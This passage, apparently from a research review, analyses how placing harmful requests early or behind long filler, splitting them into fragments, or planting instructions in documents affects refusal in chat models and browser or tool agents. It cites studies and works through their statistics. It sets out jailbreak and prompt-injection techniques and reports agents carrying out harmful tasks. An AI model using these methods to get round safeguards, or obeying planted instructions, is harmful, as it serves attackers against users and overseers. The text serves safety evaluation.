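This could have contributed to Qwen2.5's drop in attack success in the middle. It cannot explain the drop alone, because Llama was given the same wording and its attack success in the middle was between its rates at the start and the end. The comparison between the start and the end has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the two linking phrases differ slightly. Using a single phrase that makes sense in any position, such as one referring to "the rest of this message", would remove this difference.

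The wording matters more when comparing a bare request with one that has filler. Only the request with filler had a linking phrase, which told the model to base its answer on a long text. This may make a harmful request look like a reading exercise. The phrase could therefore account for part of the initial increase in attack success, but not for any further increase between, say, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, because it is the same at both lengths.

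### Sampling error

With 80 requests, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 0.056,

or 5.6 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7.9 points if the samples are independent. Only differences of more than about 15 points would then be clearly distinguishable from chance.

The same 80 requests appeared at every position, so the samples were not independent. This usually makes the comparison more precise, but how much more depends on how many individual results changed. A 10-point difference between the start and the end is a net difference of eight requests. Suppose nine requests succeeded only at the start and one succeeded only at the end. If position had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. If 20 succeeded only at the start and 12 only at the end, the net difference would still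 be eight, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Judging the curves properly therefore requires the results for individual requests.

The number of replies per request also matters. Llama's and Qwen2.5's rates in the length test correspond to 19, 47 and 34 of the 80 requests, which would fit one reply per request. Mistral's 54.5% does not correspond to a whole number of requests, so the procedure may have varied. Shah and colleagues averaged the results of 100 runs per request in an analysis of repeated attacks, but they do not mention repeated runs for the position test. More runs would reduce the effect of randomness in individual replies, though the results would still depend on which 80 requests were chosen.

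The order of the results is some evidence of a position effect, even without their sizes. If position had no effect, Llama's attack success rates would appear in the observed order once in 120 times with five positions, or once in six times with three, ignoring ties. The matching fall in the non-refusal rate adds little evidence, because both rates come from the same replies and a refused request can hardly also count as fulfilled.

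The two rates normally rise and fall together, but Qwen2.5's moved in opposite directions when the request was in the middle, which is harder to explain by chance than a dip in one of them. A replication with HarmBench's full 400 text items could measure smaller effects. For rates near 50%, about 390 requests per position give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, even with independent samples.

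### Missed refusals and older models

Shah and colleagues looked for refusal phrases at the beginning of each reply. This method could miss more refusals when the request is at the start or in the middle of the input than when it is at the end, even if the model declined equally often at all three positions. A model may comment on the text before declining when 20,000 tokens of it follow the request, but is more likely to open with the refusal when the request comes last.

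Attack success does not depend on the phrase list, so missed refusals cannot explain why Llama gave fewer harmful answers to requests at the end. For Qwen2.5, the classifier found that attack success was lowest for requests in the middle, but the finding that it also refused least there is less secure because it depends entirely on the phrase list. If the list missed many refusals in the middle, Qwen2.5 may have refused more often there than the rates suggest.

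This problem could get much worse if the test were repeated on newer models with the same kind of list. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how models phrase refusals, models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the share was between 0% and 4%. A list that relies on apologies would therefore miss most refusals by recent models. It might still catch other fixed expressions, such as "I cannot", but a judge that reads the whole reply would be more reliable.

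The position test used 2024 models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, in small versions with about 8 billion and 7 billion parameters. Larger models with more training on long inputs could respond differently. The only commercial model in the length test, Gemini 2.0 Flash, changed so little that Shah and colleagues describe it as notably robust. They report no chat results by position for it. The position effect may therefore be specific to models with weak safety training. Without filler, all three models fulfilled almost a quarter of the harmful requests, so a lower starting rate does not explain why Gemini changed less.

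### Two conflicting explanations

Shah and colleagues suggest that a request at the start is more likely to succeed because the start of the input receives more attention and models give later instructions less priority. They add that the model's safety mechanisms have little opportunity to override a reply to an early request, and they repeat this explanation on the project's website.

In the other account, models give more weight to nearby text while they write, so a request at the start has less influence because it is far from the reply. Safety training adds to the problem because its examples usually place a refusal directly after the request.

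In the first of these accounts, early requests have more influence on the model than late ones, and in the second they have less. The refusal results fit the first account poorly. If models gave late instructions less priority, they should refuse fewer late requests as well as fulfil fewer of them, but both models refused more often when the request was at the end of the input than when it was at the start. The remark about safety mechanisms is also hard to reconcile with how chat models work. The model processes the entire input before it writes the first word of its reply, so an early request does not get an earlier reply.

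The explanation based on nearby text accounts for the additional refusals when the request is at the end, but it does not by itself account for the decline in harmful answers, because a nearby request should be easier to fulfil as well as easier to refuse. Distance must therefore affect refusal more than compliance. One conjecture is that this difference comes from training, if models saw many harmless requests separated from their answers by long documents but few harmful requests separated from refusals in the same way.

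Keeping the request at the end and adding filler before it would distinguish the two accounts, because the request's distance from the answer stays at zero. If distance explains the results, the model should refuse about as often after 20,000 tokens of filler as it does with none. If earlier text takes priority over later instructions, both refusals and harmful answers should become less common as the filler grows. Shah and colleagues' length test cannot show which happens, because the request always came first.

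They also suggest that filler on the subject of the request has more effect than random code because the model attends to relevant text, which draws attention away from the harmful task. Irrelevant text, they argue, gets little attention and so leaves the model's processing of the request unchanged. But in this test the request came first, so neither kind of filler could change the model's internal state at the words of the request. Relevant filler must instead affect later steps, such as how the model uses the request when it begins its reply. Finding out how would require measurements inside the model.

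### Placing the user's query last

Shah and colleagues recommend that software for long documents automatically place the user's query at the end of the input. Their evidence is the position test, which used two small models and one length of filler, and a browser-agent experiment with a result in the same direction. This supports the view that the end is safer than the start, at least for these models, but not that placing the query there is a safeguard in itself.

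It is unclear whether a harmful request succeeds more often after long filler than with no filler. Shah and colleagues compare the start and end placements only in words and give no attack success rate for the end. That rate could be lower than at the start but still well above Llama's 23.7% without filler. They also describe an earlier method, the Cognitive Overload attack, which gives a model demanding tasks, such as coding challenges, before the harmful question. Placing the request late therefore does not by itself protect a model. The two methods may favour different placements because these tasks differ from ordinary prose.

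Software can apply the rule only if it can identify the query. A program with separate fields for a document and a question can always put the question last. But in a chat window, the user enters everything in one message and can put the request first. A user could also hide a harmful request in the document field and type a harmless question in the question field. The software would then put the harmless question last and leave the harmful request in the document.

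The rule is also harder to apply in a conversation, because the model's reply and each later turn add text after the query. If a user returns to an earlier harmful request by writing only "continue", that word is last and the request is further back. The software would have to recognize the reference and restate the request at the end, which the position test did not examine.

The paper's introduction gives a slightly different version of the advice, recommending that user-provided goals go at the end of system prompts. A system prompt contains the developer's instructions and normally comes before the conversation. Models may treat text there as more authoritative than text in a user's message, so moving a user's request there could change more than its position. The chat test did not compare requests in the system prompt with requests in the user's message.

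Placing the query last would probably make models only slightly less useful, since the retrieval tests generally found that models use information near the end well. But Shah and colleagues did not test harmless requests by position, so they have no direct support for their claim that their finding about position "does not affect model capability". For Qwen2.5, they themselves attribute the low attack success in the middle of the input to a loss of ability. Putting requests last could also lead a model to refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how a poison works, and a test of the advice would need to measure this too.

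A determined attacker can also try more than once. To study repeated attempts, Shah and colleagues used the formula

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, N is the number of attempts and P is the chance that at least one succeeds. They estimated p separately for each request and averaged the resulting values of P. In a hypothetical case where p is 0.50 at the start and 0.25 at the end for every request, five attempts raise the chance of success to 97% at the start and 76% at the end. The end is still safer, but its advantage is smaller than after a single attempt. If some requests never succeed at the end, more attempts will not help with those, so the average for the end would rise more slowly.

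Longer inputs leave an attacker with fewer attempts for the same amount of computation. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, Shah and colleagues found that about 1,000 tokens of filler worked best, which allows about nine attempts. With 50,000 tokens, the best length was 10,000, which allows about five. These calculations also kept the request at the start. It is unknown whether filler would be worth the extra computation if the attacker's request always came last. If it were not, the placement rule would remove this attack's main advantage, although the attacker could still make repeated short attempts.

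### Later evidence

Leaving aside developers' own safety reports, no other group appears to have published a replication of the chat position test as of October 2026. The closest later experiment, by Fu and colleagues, placed the harmful material inside a document and always put a neutral query last, so it did not test harmful requests given as the user's own instruction.

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,543 tasks with documents averaging 5,424 words, is closer to ordinary use. Its abstract reports that relevant context and longer inputs can both increase safety risks, but does not compare instructions placed before and after the document. The results therefore support Shah and colleagues' findings on relevance and length, but not those on position.

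## Agent experiments with text before or after the task

In normal use, an agent's tool results pile up after its task, whereas few people type a request and then add 20,000 tokens of unrelated text. Two groups have tested whether it matters if text comes before or after an agent's task, and their results appear to conflict. Shah and colleagues found that their agent attempted more harmful tasks when the goal came early in the prompt. Hadeliya and colleagues found that agents completed less of a harmful task when filler came after it.

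### Where the task stands in an agent's input

Tool output makes up most of what an agent reads. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), it accounted for over 85% of content tokens by the end of a search agent's run. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) puts the figure at about 84% for software agents, based on a simulated run with average token counts. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that tool output also takes up the largest share of context in recent deployed systems, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and keeps growing during a session.

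Suppose a task follows a system prompt of 1,000 tokens, and the agent then makes ten tool calls that each return 2,000 tokens. The request's position falls from 1 to about 0.05, and its distance from the agent's next action grows from 0 to 20,000 tokens.

Some agent software instead writes a new prompt before every action, containing the task, the current page and a list of earlier actions, and the developer decides where in the prompt the task goes. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025) notes that web agents often put the user's task in the system prompt and hypothesizes that this makes them more likely to carry out harmful commands. In these agents, the task comes early and also has the authority of the system prompt.

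Access to tools also affects refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused fewer of AgentHarm's harmful tasks when they had tools than in plain conversation, and fewer still when they had to act. Isolating the effect of position therefore requires testing the same agent with the task in different places, because comparing a chatbot with an agent also changes access to tools.

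### The browser-agent test

Shah and colleagues ran such a comparison on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) introduced the set. In 47 tasks, the agent must write and spread harmful content, for example by email. The other 53 require harmful sequences of actions, such as repeated attempts to log in to someone else's account. Attack success is the share of tasks the agent attempts, whether or not it finishes them. GPT-4o's rate was 12% as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent.

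Shah and colleagues also used a GPT-4o agent whose prompt opened with general instructions. In one version, the harmful goal came next, followed by the list of possible actions, the current page, the previous actions and a worked example. In the other, the goal came after all of these. Attacks succeeded more often with the earlier goal under every prompting strategy they tried, which included the plain request and several known attack techniques, some automated and some written by people. They show the success rates in a chart but do not discuss their size.

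The goal has the same heading in both versions, so this test avoids the changes in wording that complicate the chat experiment. However, moving the goal also changes what comes right before the model's reply. This is the harmful request when the goal is last, but when the goal is first it is the worked example, which may encourage the model to produce another action in the same format. Keeping the example in one place and moving only the goal past the page and the action history would separate these effects.

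The distance between the goal and the reply is also unclear. Shah and colleagues do not report prompt lengths for this test, and Kumar and colleagues say that their imitation websites have fewer elements than real ones, so the distance could have been much shorter than the 20,000 tokens of the chat experiment. The test used only two positions, so it cannot show whether attack success dips in the middle. All the strategies used the same set of tasks, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it may seem.

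Repeated steps may have made the effect of position look larger. In some of Kumar and colleagues' runs, the agent refused several times in a row and then acted, because the software kept prompting it for the next action. Each task allowed up to ten steps. If a model had an independent 5% chance of starting the harmful task at each step, it would start within ten steps about 40% of the time, and a 15% chance would raise that to about 80%. Real steps are not independent, but a modest difference in refusal at each step can still become a large difference over a run.

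Shah and colleagues also describe initial experiments with OpenAI's o3 on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for agents with harmful side tasks. The model refused a harmful task when asked directly, but was more likely to comply when the same request was part of a long history of steps. They give no rates and did not vary the position of the request, so the cause could be the length of the history, its content or the agent setting.

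### Long text before a chat request

Kumar and colleagues checked whether long inputs alone could explain why agents refuse less than chatbots. They put the 24,927-token code of a Wikipedia page before each chat request. Attack success rose for Gemini 1.5 but not for the other seven models, and they concluded that long context alone does not jailbreak models. Shah and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about length from their chat experiments.

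The results are compatible, because the two groups put the filler in different places. Kumar and colleagues put the request at the end of the input, where Shah and colleagues had found that attacks succeeded less often than at the start. Kumar and colleagues also used web-page code as filler, and in the chat experiments random code had much less effect than prose about the subject of the request. Their result therefore shows only that unrelated text before a request had little effect on most of these models.

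This check also provides some of the missing evidence on whether a request at the end succeeds more often after long filler than without any. For seven of eight models, the request did not succeed more often, but attack success was already low without the page, so a decrease would have been hard to detect. Kumar and colleagues do not report refusals separately in this check, so it is unclear whether the models refused as readily as before or had more trouble with the task.

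### The AgentHarm filler study

Hadeliya and colleagues controlled the length of the filler directly. They used AgentHarm's public test set, which has 176 samples made from 44 tasks. Each task comes in four versions, with or without detailed instructions and with or without a hint naming the first tool to call. For their main results, they used only the easiest version, which has both aids, to reduce failures unrelated to length. These results therefore rest on 44 tasks, which the researchers ran at least three times with different random seeds.

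They added up to 200,000 tokens of filler, or less where a model could not accept that much. There were four kinds:

- random tokens, in the same fixed sequence for every model
- fiction in one of five genres
- text related to the category of harm, mostly from Wikipedia
- descriptions of other AgentHarm tasks, with an instruction to ignore them and do only the main task

The last kind includes other tasks, some of them harmful, so a model could refuse because of those tasks or start working on the wrong one.

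The filler went either between the system prompt and the task ("before") or directly after the task ("after"). The distance between the task and the model's output starts close to zero when the filler comes before the task, and at the full length of the filler when it comes after. In both cases, the distance grows as tool results come in.

The results for refusal use random tokens placed after the task:

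| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks as filler grows | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rises from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Falls from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Falls from about 80%, to about 10% or about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Falls slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then rises near the model's limit | Falls by about 10 points |
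| GPT-5 | Stays very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

Hadeliya and colleagues report in their abstract that Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but in their results section they report that it halved, which would put it at about 40%. Both accounts describe a clear decrease, but its size is uncertain.

The increase in GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate is too large to be sampling noise. With 44 tasks, the 35-point difference between 5% and 40% has a standard error of about 8 points. But the model refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its performance kept getting worse.

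GPT-4.1-nano's harm score fell to about a third of its starting value, and more refusals explain only part of that drop. The share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from 95% to 60%, a factor of 0.63, and its score on harmless tasks fell by half. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.63 × 0.5 ≈ 0.32, close to the observed third. This estimate is rough because it assumes that refused tasks score zero and that the model refused no harmless tasks, but it suggests that lost ability mattered at least as much as refusal.

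Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more harm, as Grok 4 Fast's results show. Its performance dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens on both harmful and harmless tasks. By 200,000 tokens, it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks, so it mostly failed at the harmful ones it had stopped refusing.

The refusal rates are not fully comparable between models. GPT-4.1-nano judged the responses of three of the four models, including its own. For GPT-5, Hadeliya and colleagues switched to GPT-4o and a stricter prompt because GPT-4.1-nano missed refusals in which the model offered a harmless alternative. If the other models also did this, their refusals may have been undercounted. The researchers also accessed some models through an outside provider, whose own safety filters may have caused some of the refusals.

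### What the before-and-after figure measures

Hadeliya and colleagues compared filler before and after the task for GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, again with random tokens. Performance on harmful tasks got worse faster when the filler came after the task. They suggest that the models had trouble attending to instructions across such a long gap, which would be rare in training.

The figure plots the harm score, not refusal, and an agent can lose points either way, by refusing or by failing at the task. It could even refuse less often with filler after the task and still score lower. The following invented results would all produce harm scores of 0.40 with filler before the task and 0.20 with filler after it, if refused runs score zero:

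| Refusal, filler before | Refusal, filler after | Average score of other runs, before | Average score of other runs, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.29 |

Position affects only the agent's ability to finish the task in the first row, and only refusal in the second. In the third, the agent refuses less often when filler follows the task, as expected if distance reduces refusal, but its reduced ability to finish the task outweighs the drop in refusals.

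Long filler after the task also made agents fail at harmless tasks, which they had little reason to refuse, so the second row is unlikely to be the full explanation. These results don't show which of the other patterns is closer to the truth. That would require refusal rates and harmless-task scores for both placements at the same lengths. Hadeliya and colleagues' conclusion about placement concerns performance, and their figure supports it.

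### Why the results differ

Both agent studies compared tasks placed early in the input with tasks placed late, but they measured different outcomes. BrowserART counts attempts, and an agent can attempt a task by typing one harmful email. AgentHarm tasks require between two and eight different tools. An agent that attempts every task but loses track halfway through would score much lower on AgentHarm's harm score than on BrowserART's measure.

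This difference matters more in longer prompts. In a moderately long prompt, an agent may still be able to carry out a task placed at the beginning, so any weakening of refusal leads to more harm. In a very long one, it may fail at the task even if it doesn't refuse. Suppose an agent refuses 40% of early tasks and 60% of late ones. If it scores 0.9 on the tasks it doesn't refuse in both positions, the harm scores are 0.54 for early tasks and 0.36 for late ones. If long filler reduces its score on those tasks to 0.3 for early ones and 0.7 for late ones, the harm scores become 0.18 and 0.28, so late tasks now produce more harm even though the refusal rates haven't changed.

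The numbers in this example are invented, but Hadeliya and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V3.1 fit its first part. With up to 50,000 tokens of filler after the task, the model's refusal rate fell slightly and its harm score rose. There is no comparison with filler before the task for this model, so the same change might have occurred with the filler there.

In ordinary use, an agent usually takes more steps as its context grows and the task gets further away. Something can go wrong at each step, so length is not the only possible cause of its failures. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared normal agent runs with padded ones. The padded runs had a lower success rate throughout, but success fell at about the same rate in both as the number of steps increased. Hadeliya and colleagues varied the filler for a fixed set of tasks, so longer tasks cannot explain their results.

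The two tests also used different filler. In the browser test, the text after the goal included the page and the action history, which the agent needed to choose its next action. The before-and-after test on AgentHarm used random tokens, which no agent would normally have to read. When the filler came after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's harm score was highest with fiction, followed by related text, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Grok 4 Fast's scores were similar for all four kinds of filler.

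Some of the models also had little room to refuse less. GPT-4.1-nano refused only about 5% of tasks even without filler. Grok 4 Fast began at about 80% and refused less as the filler grew, which fits the idea that refusal weakens with distance. But it was also losing the ability to do any task, and its refusal rate with filler before the task has not been published. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the GPT-4o agent attempted most harmful tasks even without an added attack.

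Finally, the two setups differ in whether a task placed last stays close to the agent's next action. The browser prompt restates the goal before every action, so a goal at the end always comes right before the reply. In AgentHarm, the user states the task only once, so even when the filler comes first, tool results soon separate the task from the agent's next action.

The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. The browser test is evidence that an early goal makes a GPT-4o agent more willing to start a harmful task. The AgentHarm test shows that long filler after a task makes two other models worse at completing it. It does not show whether they would refuse an early task more often than a late one.

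### Refusals after the first tool calls

An agent can also start a harmful task and refuse partway through. *SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark for web agents, treats delayed refusal as a separate risk level between immediate refusal and a failed attempt. By the time it refuses, the agent may already have collected information about a victim or contacted an outside service.

Hadeliya and colleagues counted a refusal as delayed if the agent had made at least one tool call. Only a small percentage of refusals were delayed, but the proportion grew with long filler, especially for Grok 4 Fast. They suggest that long inputs make the model less able to detect harm early, so it recognizes the harm only after starting work. The analysis covers only random filler after the task, so it does not show whether filler before the task would have the same effect. The proportion could also grow if immediate refusals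 became less common while the number of delayed ones stayed the same.

Agents often refuse late even without added filler. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate smartphones, GPT-5.4-medium refused 37.9% of misuse tasks at the first step, but 76% at some point during the full run. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4.4% at the first step and 14% over the full run, and Seed-2.0-Pro refused 7.5% and 20%. Each additional step gives the agent another chance to refuse, so the higher totals do not mean that it is more likely to refuse at a later step than at the first.

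An agent may refuse late because it has only then reached the harmful part of the task. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) describes an agent that looked up public information and saved notes, then refused to create a false identity and send an email with a suspicious link. Hadeliya and colleagues propose a similar explanation for AgentHarm: a model may be willing to run a search but not to post the result. But AgentHarm's tasks are openly malicious from the start, so an agent has less reason to wait before refusing.

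Some agents refuse only after several tool calls, when the original request is further back than it was at the start. This is hard to explain if refusal depends only on distance from that request. The agent's next action may bring the harm back into recent text. For example, an agent about to send a threatening message has to plan or write it, even if the user's request is now 50,000 tokens back. Refusal may therefore depend on the distance to the latest sign of harm, which neither the browser test nor the AgentHarm filler study measured.

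## Experiments that put the request inside the document

In the chat and agent experiments, the harmful request was also the instruction the model was answering. Fu and colleagues separated the two by putting the harmful material inside the text of old books and adding a neutral query after it. In their position test, moving the material hardly changed the safety ratio. Some prompt injection studies, which use inputs with a similar layout, found that the position of a planted instruction made a large difference.

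### Whole and split requests

Fu and colleagues used the first 100 AdvBench requests and 15 models, among them GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-Sonnet-4.5. Each request appeared whole in one condition and as fragments in three others, which differed in how much reasoning it took to put the fragments together. The researchers ran each condition with no book text, with 16,000 tokens and with 64,000, or 1,200 inputs per model. The average safety ratios were:

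| Inserted material | No book text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Fragments, average of three conditions | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Most models almost never fulfilled a whole request, even when it was placed at random in 64,000 tokens. The exception was Gemini-3-Flash, whose safety ratio for whole requests fell to 72% at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000. It accounts for more than half of the average decline at 64,000 tokens, where the other 14 models averaged about 97%.

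The ratios for whole requests were also high in larger tests. With all 520 AdvBench requests, three models averaged 100%, 98% and 97% at the three lengths. With 100 requests from HarmBench, the ratios for two models stayed between 88% and 98%.

Splitting the requests had a much larger effect than adding text. Without any book text, the safety ratio was 44 points lower for fragments than for whole requests, and at both longer lengths it was 53 points lower. The choice of requests can't explain gaps this large, since the 95% intervals were 40 to 48 points and 49 to 56 points when Fu and colleagues resampled the 100 requests. They conclude that models are better at refusing when harm is explicit than when it has to be inferred.

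The fragments also differ from the request in that they are statements of fact and may contain details that belong in the answer. A model given fragments can reply largely by restating the document, while a model given only the request has to supply the content itself. Some models may be more willing to summarize harmful material than to produce it, even if they recognize the harm in both cases. The gap may therefore overstate how often models fail to infer a harmful purpose.

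### Whether the models found the material

The safety ratio also counts a response as safe when the model overlooks the material. To test whether models could find and combine the material, Fu and colleagues prepared harmless objectives in the same way. GPT-oss-20b retrieved whole harmless items 95% of the time with no book text, 90% at 16,000 tokens and 75% at 64,000. With fragments, its accuracy was mostly 95% to 100%. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini-3-Flash also combined harmless fragments correctly at least 95% of the time at every length.

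The decline to 75% affects how to interpret GPT-oss-20b's safety ratio for whole requests, which was 99.2% at 64,000 tokens in the test with all 520 requests. If the model misses harmful requests as often as harmless ones, it refused at most about 75% of them, and most of the remaining replies counted as safe because it had missed the request. On that assumption, it complied with only about 1% of the harmful requests it found (the 0.8% of harmful completions divided by 75%).

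The same calculation gives a different result for GPT-oss-120b with fragments. With no book text, the model fulfilled 7% to 10% of the harmful objectives, depending on the condition. At 64,000 tokens it fulfilled 56% to 63%, while still reconstructing 95% to 100% of the harmless ones. Its estimated compliance rate for objectives it had reconstructed thus rose from about 10% to about 60%. For Gemini-3-Flash at 64,000 tokens, the estimated rate is over 90%. With long inputs, these models could evidently still do the task but were much less likely to refuse it.

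These estimates assume that harmful and harmless objectives are equally easy to reconstruct. They may also rest on few harmless examples. All the published accuracies are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 objectives per condition. If there were 20, the fall from 95% to 75% is a difference of four objectives, and a single miss is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 25%.

Not every model became less safe in longer inputs. In the condition that required the most reasoning, the safety ratio of Qwen3-next-80b-a3b-thinking rose from 29% with no book text to 61% at 16,000 tokens and 64% at 64,000. The model may have refused more often, or more often failed to find or combine the fragments. Giving it the same task with harmless requests would help distinguish the two explanations.

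### The position test

In an appendix, Fu and colleagues tested the effect of position on GPT-oss-120b. They divided the document into four regions (start, early middle, late middle and end) and varied which region held the fragments, while keeping the same harmful objective and the same way of splitting it. They chart the safety ratios and report only small differences between regions at 16,000 tokens, with no pronounced dip in the middle. They conclude that difficult locations in the document do not explain why models were less safe with long inputs.

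Using fragments made an effect of position easier to detect. GPT-oss-120b's average safety ratio for fragments was 58% at 16,000 tokens and 40% at 64,000, so position could have raised or lowered it. For whole requests in the larger test, the ratio was 99% and 97%, so even a region with twice the average failure rate would have looked safe.

Gemini-3-Flash would be a better model for testing whole requests by position, because it fulfilled 45 of 100 requests at 64,000 tokens. The requests were already placed at random, so the existing replies could be sorted by position. With about 25 requests in each quarter of the document, each quarter's fulfillment rate would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. Only a difference of nearly 30 points between two quarters would be clear, and detecting a smaller one would require more requests.

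The published test has a similar limit. If each region received all 100 requests once and the samples were independent, the difference between two regions at 16,000 tokens would have a standard error of about 7 points. A stable safety ratio therefore does not rule out a modest effect of position.

The safety ratio could also stay flat if the model reconstructed fewer objectives but complied with a larger share of those it did reconstruct. Suppose that at the start of the document it reconstructs every objective and complies with 42% of them, while in the middle it reconstructs only 70% but complies with 60% of those. It fulfils 42% of the objectives in both places, so the safety ratio is 58% in both, yet refusals fall from 58% to 28%. For GPT-oss-120b, the harmless control makes such a large cancellation unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible. The model reconstructed nearly all the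 harmless objectives from fragments scattered through the document, so it can't have missed many in the middle.

GPT-oss-120b writes out its reasoning before it answers, which may also have reduced the effect of position. In published examples from the smaller GPT-oss-20b, the reasoning repeats the inserted material and then, in some cases, discusses whether to refuse. This repetition puts the material close to the reply, wherever it was in the document. GPT-oss-120b was also much safer at higher reasoning settings. At 64,000 tokens, its safety ratio for fragments was 12% at the low setting, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Repeating the position test at the low setting, or with a model that does not reason before answering, such as GPT-4.1, would show whether the flat result depends on reasoning.

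### Distance between the fragments

The distance between fragments mattered more for GPT-oss-120b than their place in the document. Fu and colleagues compared fragments that stood next to each other, fragments within a window covering a quarter of the text, and fragments spread over all of it. The following safety ratios are averages over inputs of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens:

| Model | Side by side | Within a quarter of the text | Spread throughout |
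|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 86% | 68% | 68% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 74% | 73% | 72% |

GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio fell by 18 points when the fragments were separated. Separation should make the fragments harder to find and combine, which alone would have reduced harmful completions and raised the ratio. The model must therefore have complied more often with objectives it had reconstructed. It may recognize the harm more easily when the fragments form one passage.

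Once the fragments were separated, the amount of text between them made little difference. In 1,000-token inputs, GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio was 92% when the fragments were adjacent, 79% when they were spread over about 250 tokens, and 77% when they were spread over the whole input. Longer inputs also lowered the ratio for adjacent fragments, from 92% at 1,000 tokens to 79% at 16,000.

Fu and colleagues also compared unrelated books with background text on the subject of the harmful objective. The safety ratio was 11 points higher with the related text at 4,000 tokens and 32 points higher at 64,000. This appears to conflict with the chat experiments, where filler on the subject of the request weakened Llama's refusals more than random code did. Fu and colleagues suggest that related text makes the harmful purpose more explicit. The fragments may also be harder to pick out among similar text,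 so the model summarizes the harmless background instead, which would raise the safety ratio without any more refusals.

### Moving information and moving an instruction

When Shah and colleagues moved a harmful request to the start of the input, they also moved the instruction that the model had to carry out or refuse. Fu and colleagues moved only the harmful material, which supplied the subject of the model's final instruction. That instruction always came immediately before the reply.

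This difference could explain why one test found an effect of position and the other did not. If refusal depends on how close the instruction is to the reply, refusal should weaken in Shah and colleagues' test as the request moves away from the reply, and stay the same in Fu and colleagues' test. If refusal depends on how close the harmful content is to the reply, both tests should show an effect. The published results fit the first possibility better.

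But the two tests also differ in other ways. Shah and colleagues used whole requests and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, neither of which reasons at length before answering. Fu and colleagues used fragments and a much larger reasoning model. Any of these differences could have removed the effect.

A more direct comparison would keep the model, document and whole request the same, and vary the positions of the request and the query independently. The request could be at the start or end of the document, and the query before or after the document. If only the query's position changed the refusal rate, distance from the instruction would be the likely cause. If moving the request changed the rate while the query stayed fixed, that would point to distance from the harmful content. Each combination would also need a harmless version, because a query placed before the document specifies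 in advance what the model should look for.

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues found that an instruction can affect refusal from the far end of a long input. They added a system prompt asking the model to consider whether the combined information could be harmful. The average safety ratio for fragments rose from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b, from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. Even at 64,000 tokens, in the condition with the most reasoning, GPT-4.1's ratio rose from 13% to 67%. Distance could still matter, because a reminder next to the reply might work better, and the system prompt's authority may have made up for its distance.

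The reminder raised the refusal rate on harmless requests about sensitive subjects from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2. The rate fell slightly for GPT-4.1.

### Instructions planted by third parties

A third party can also plant an instruction in a document. For example, an author might hide a sentence in a paper telling an AI reviewer to rate it highly. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection against agents, points out that refusal is enough when the user is the attacker, but that when a third party planted the instruction, the model must still read the text around it to finish the user's harmless task.

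The same behaviour can therefore be right in one case and wrong in the other:

| What the model does | Harmful request from the user | Instruction planted by a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks it | No harm, but no refusal either | Correct if it finishes the user's task |
| Declines the whole task | Correct | Attack fails, but so does the user's task |
| Notices it, ignores it and finishes the rest | Avoids harm if the rest is harmless | Correct |
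| Carries it out | Safety failure | Attack succeeds |

If models use information less well when it is in the middle of a document, instructions planted there should be less dangerous. A low attack success rate there would therefore not show that a model recognized an attack.

Many planted instructions also contain nothing that safety training teaches a model to refuse. In one prompt injection benchmark, the attacker wants a high rating for a paper, a place on a shortlist or approval for a code change. A user could legitimately ask a model for any of these. The model's mistake is following an instruction that came from the document, so training it to refuse fraud or weapons requests would not necessarily help.

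The two problems overlap when the planted instruction is itself harmful. In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) tested instructions to insert malicious code. GPT-4 inserted code that would alter the user's system or data less often than code that would only gather information. The researchers suggest that it recognized the intent and refused, but an attack success rate alone can't show whether the model refused an instruction, ignored it or failed to detect it.

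### Whether models obey late instructions more often

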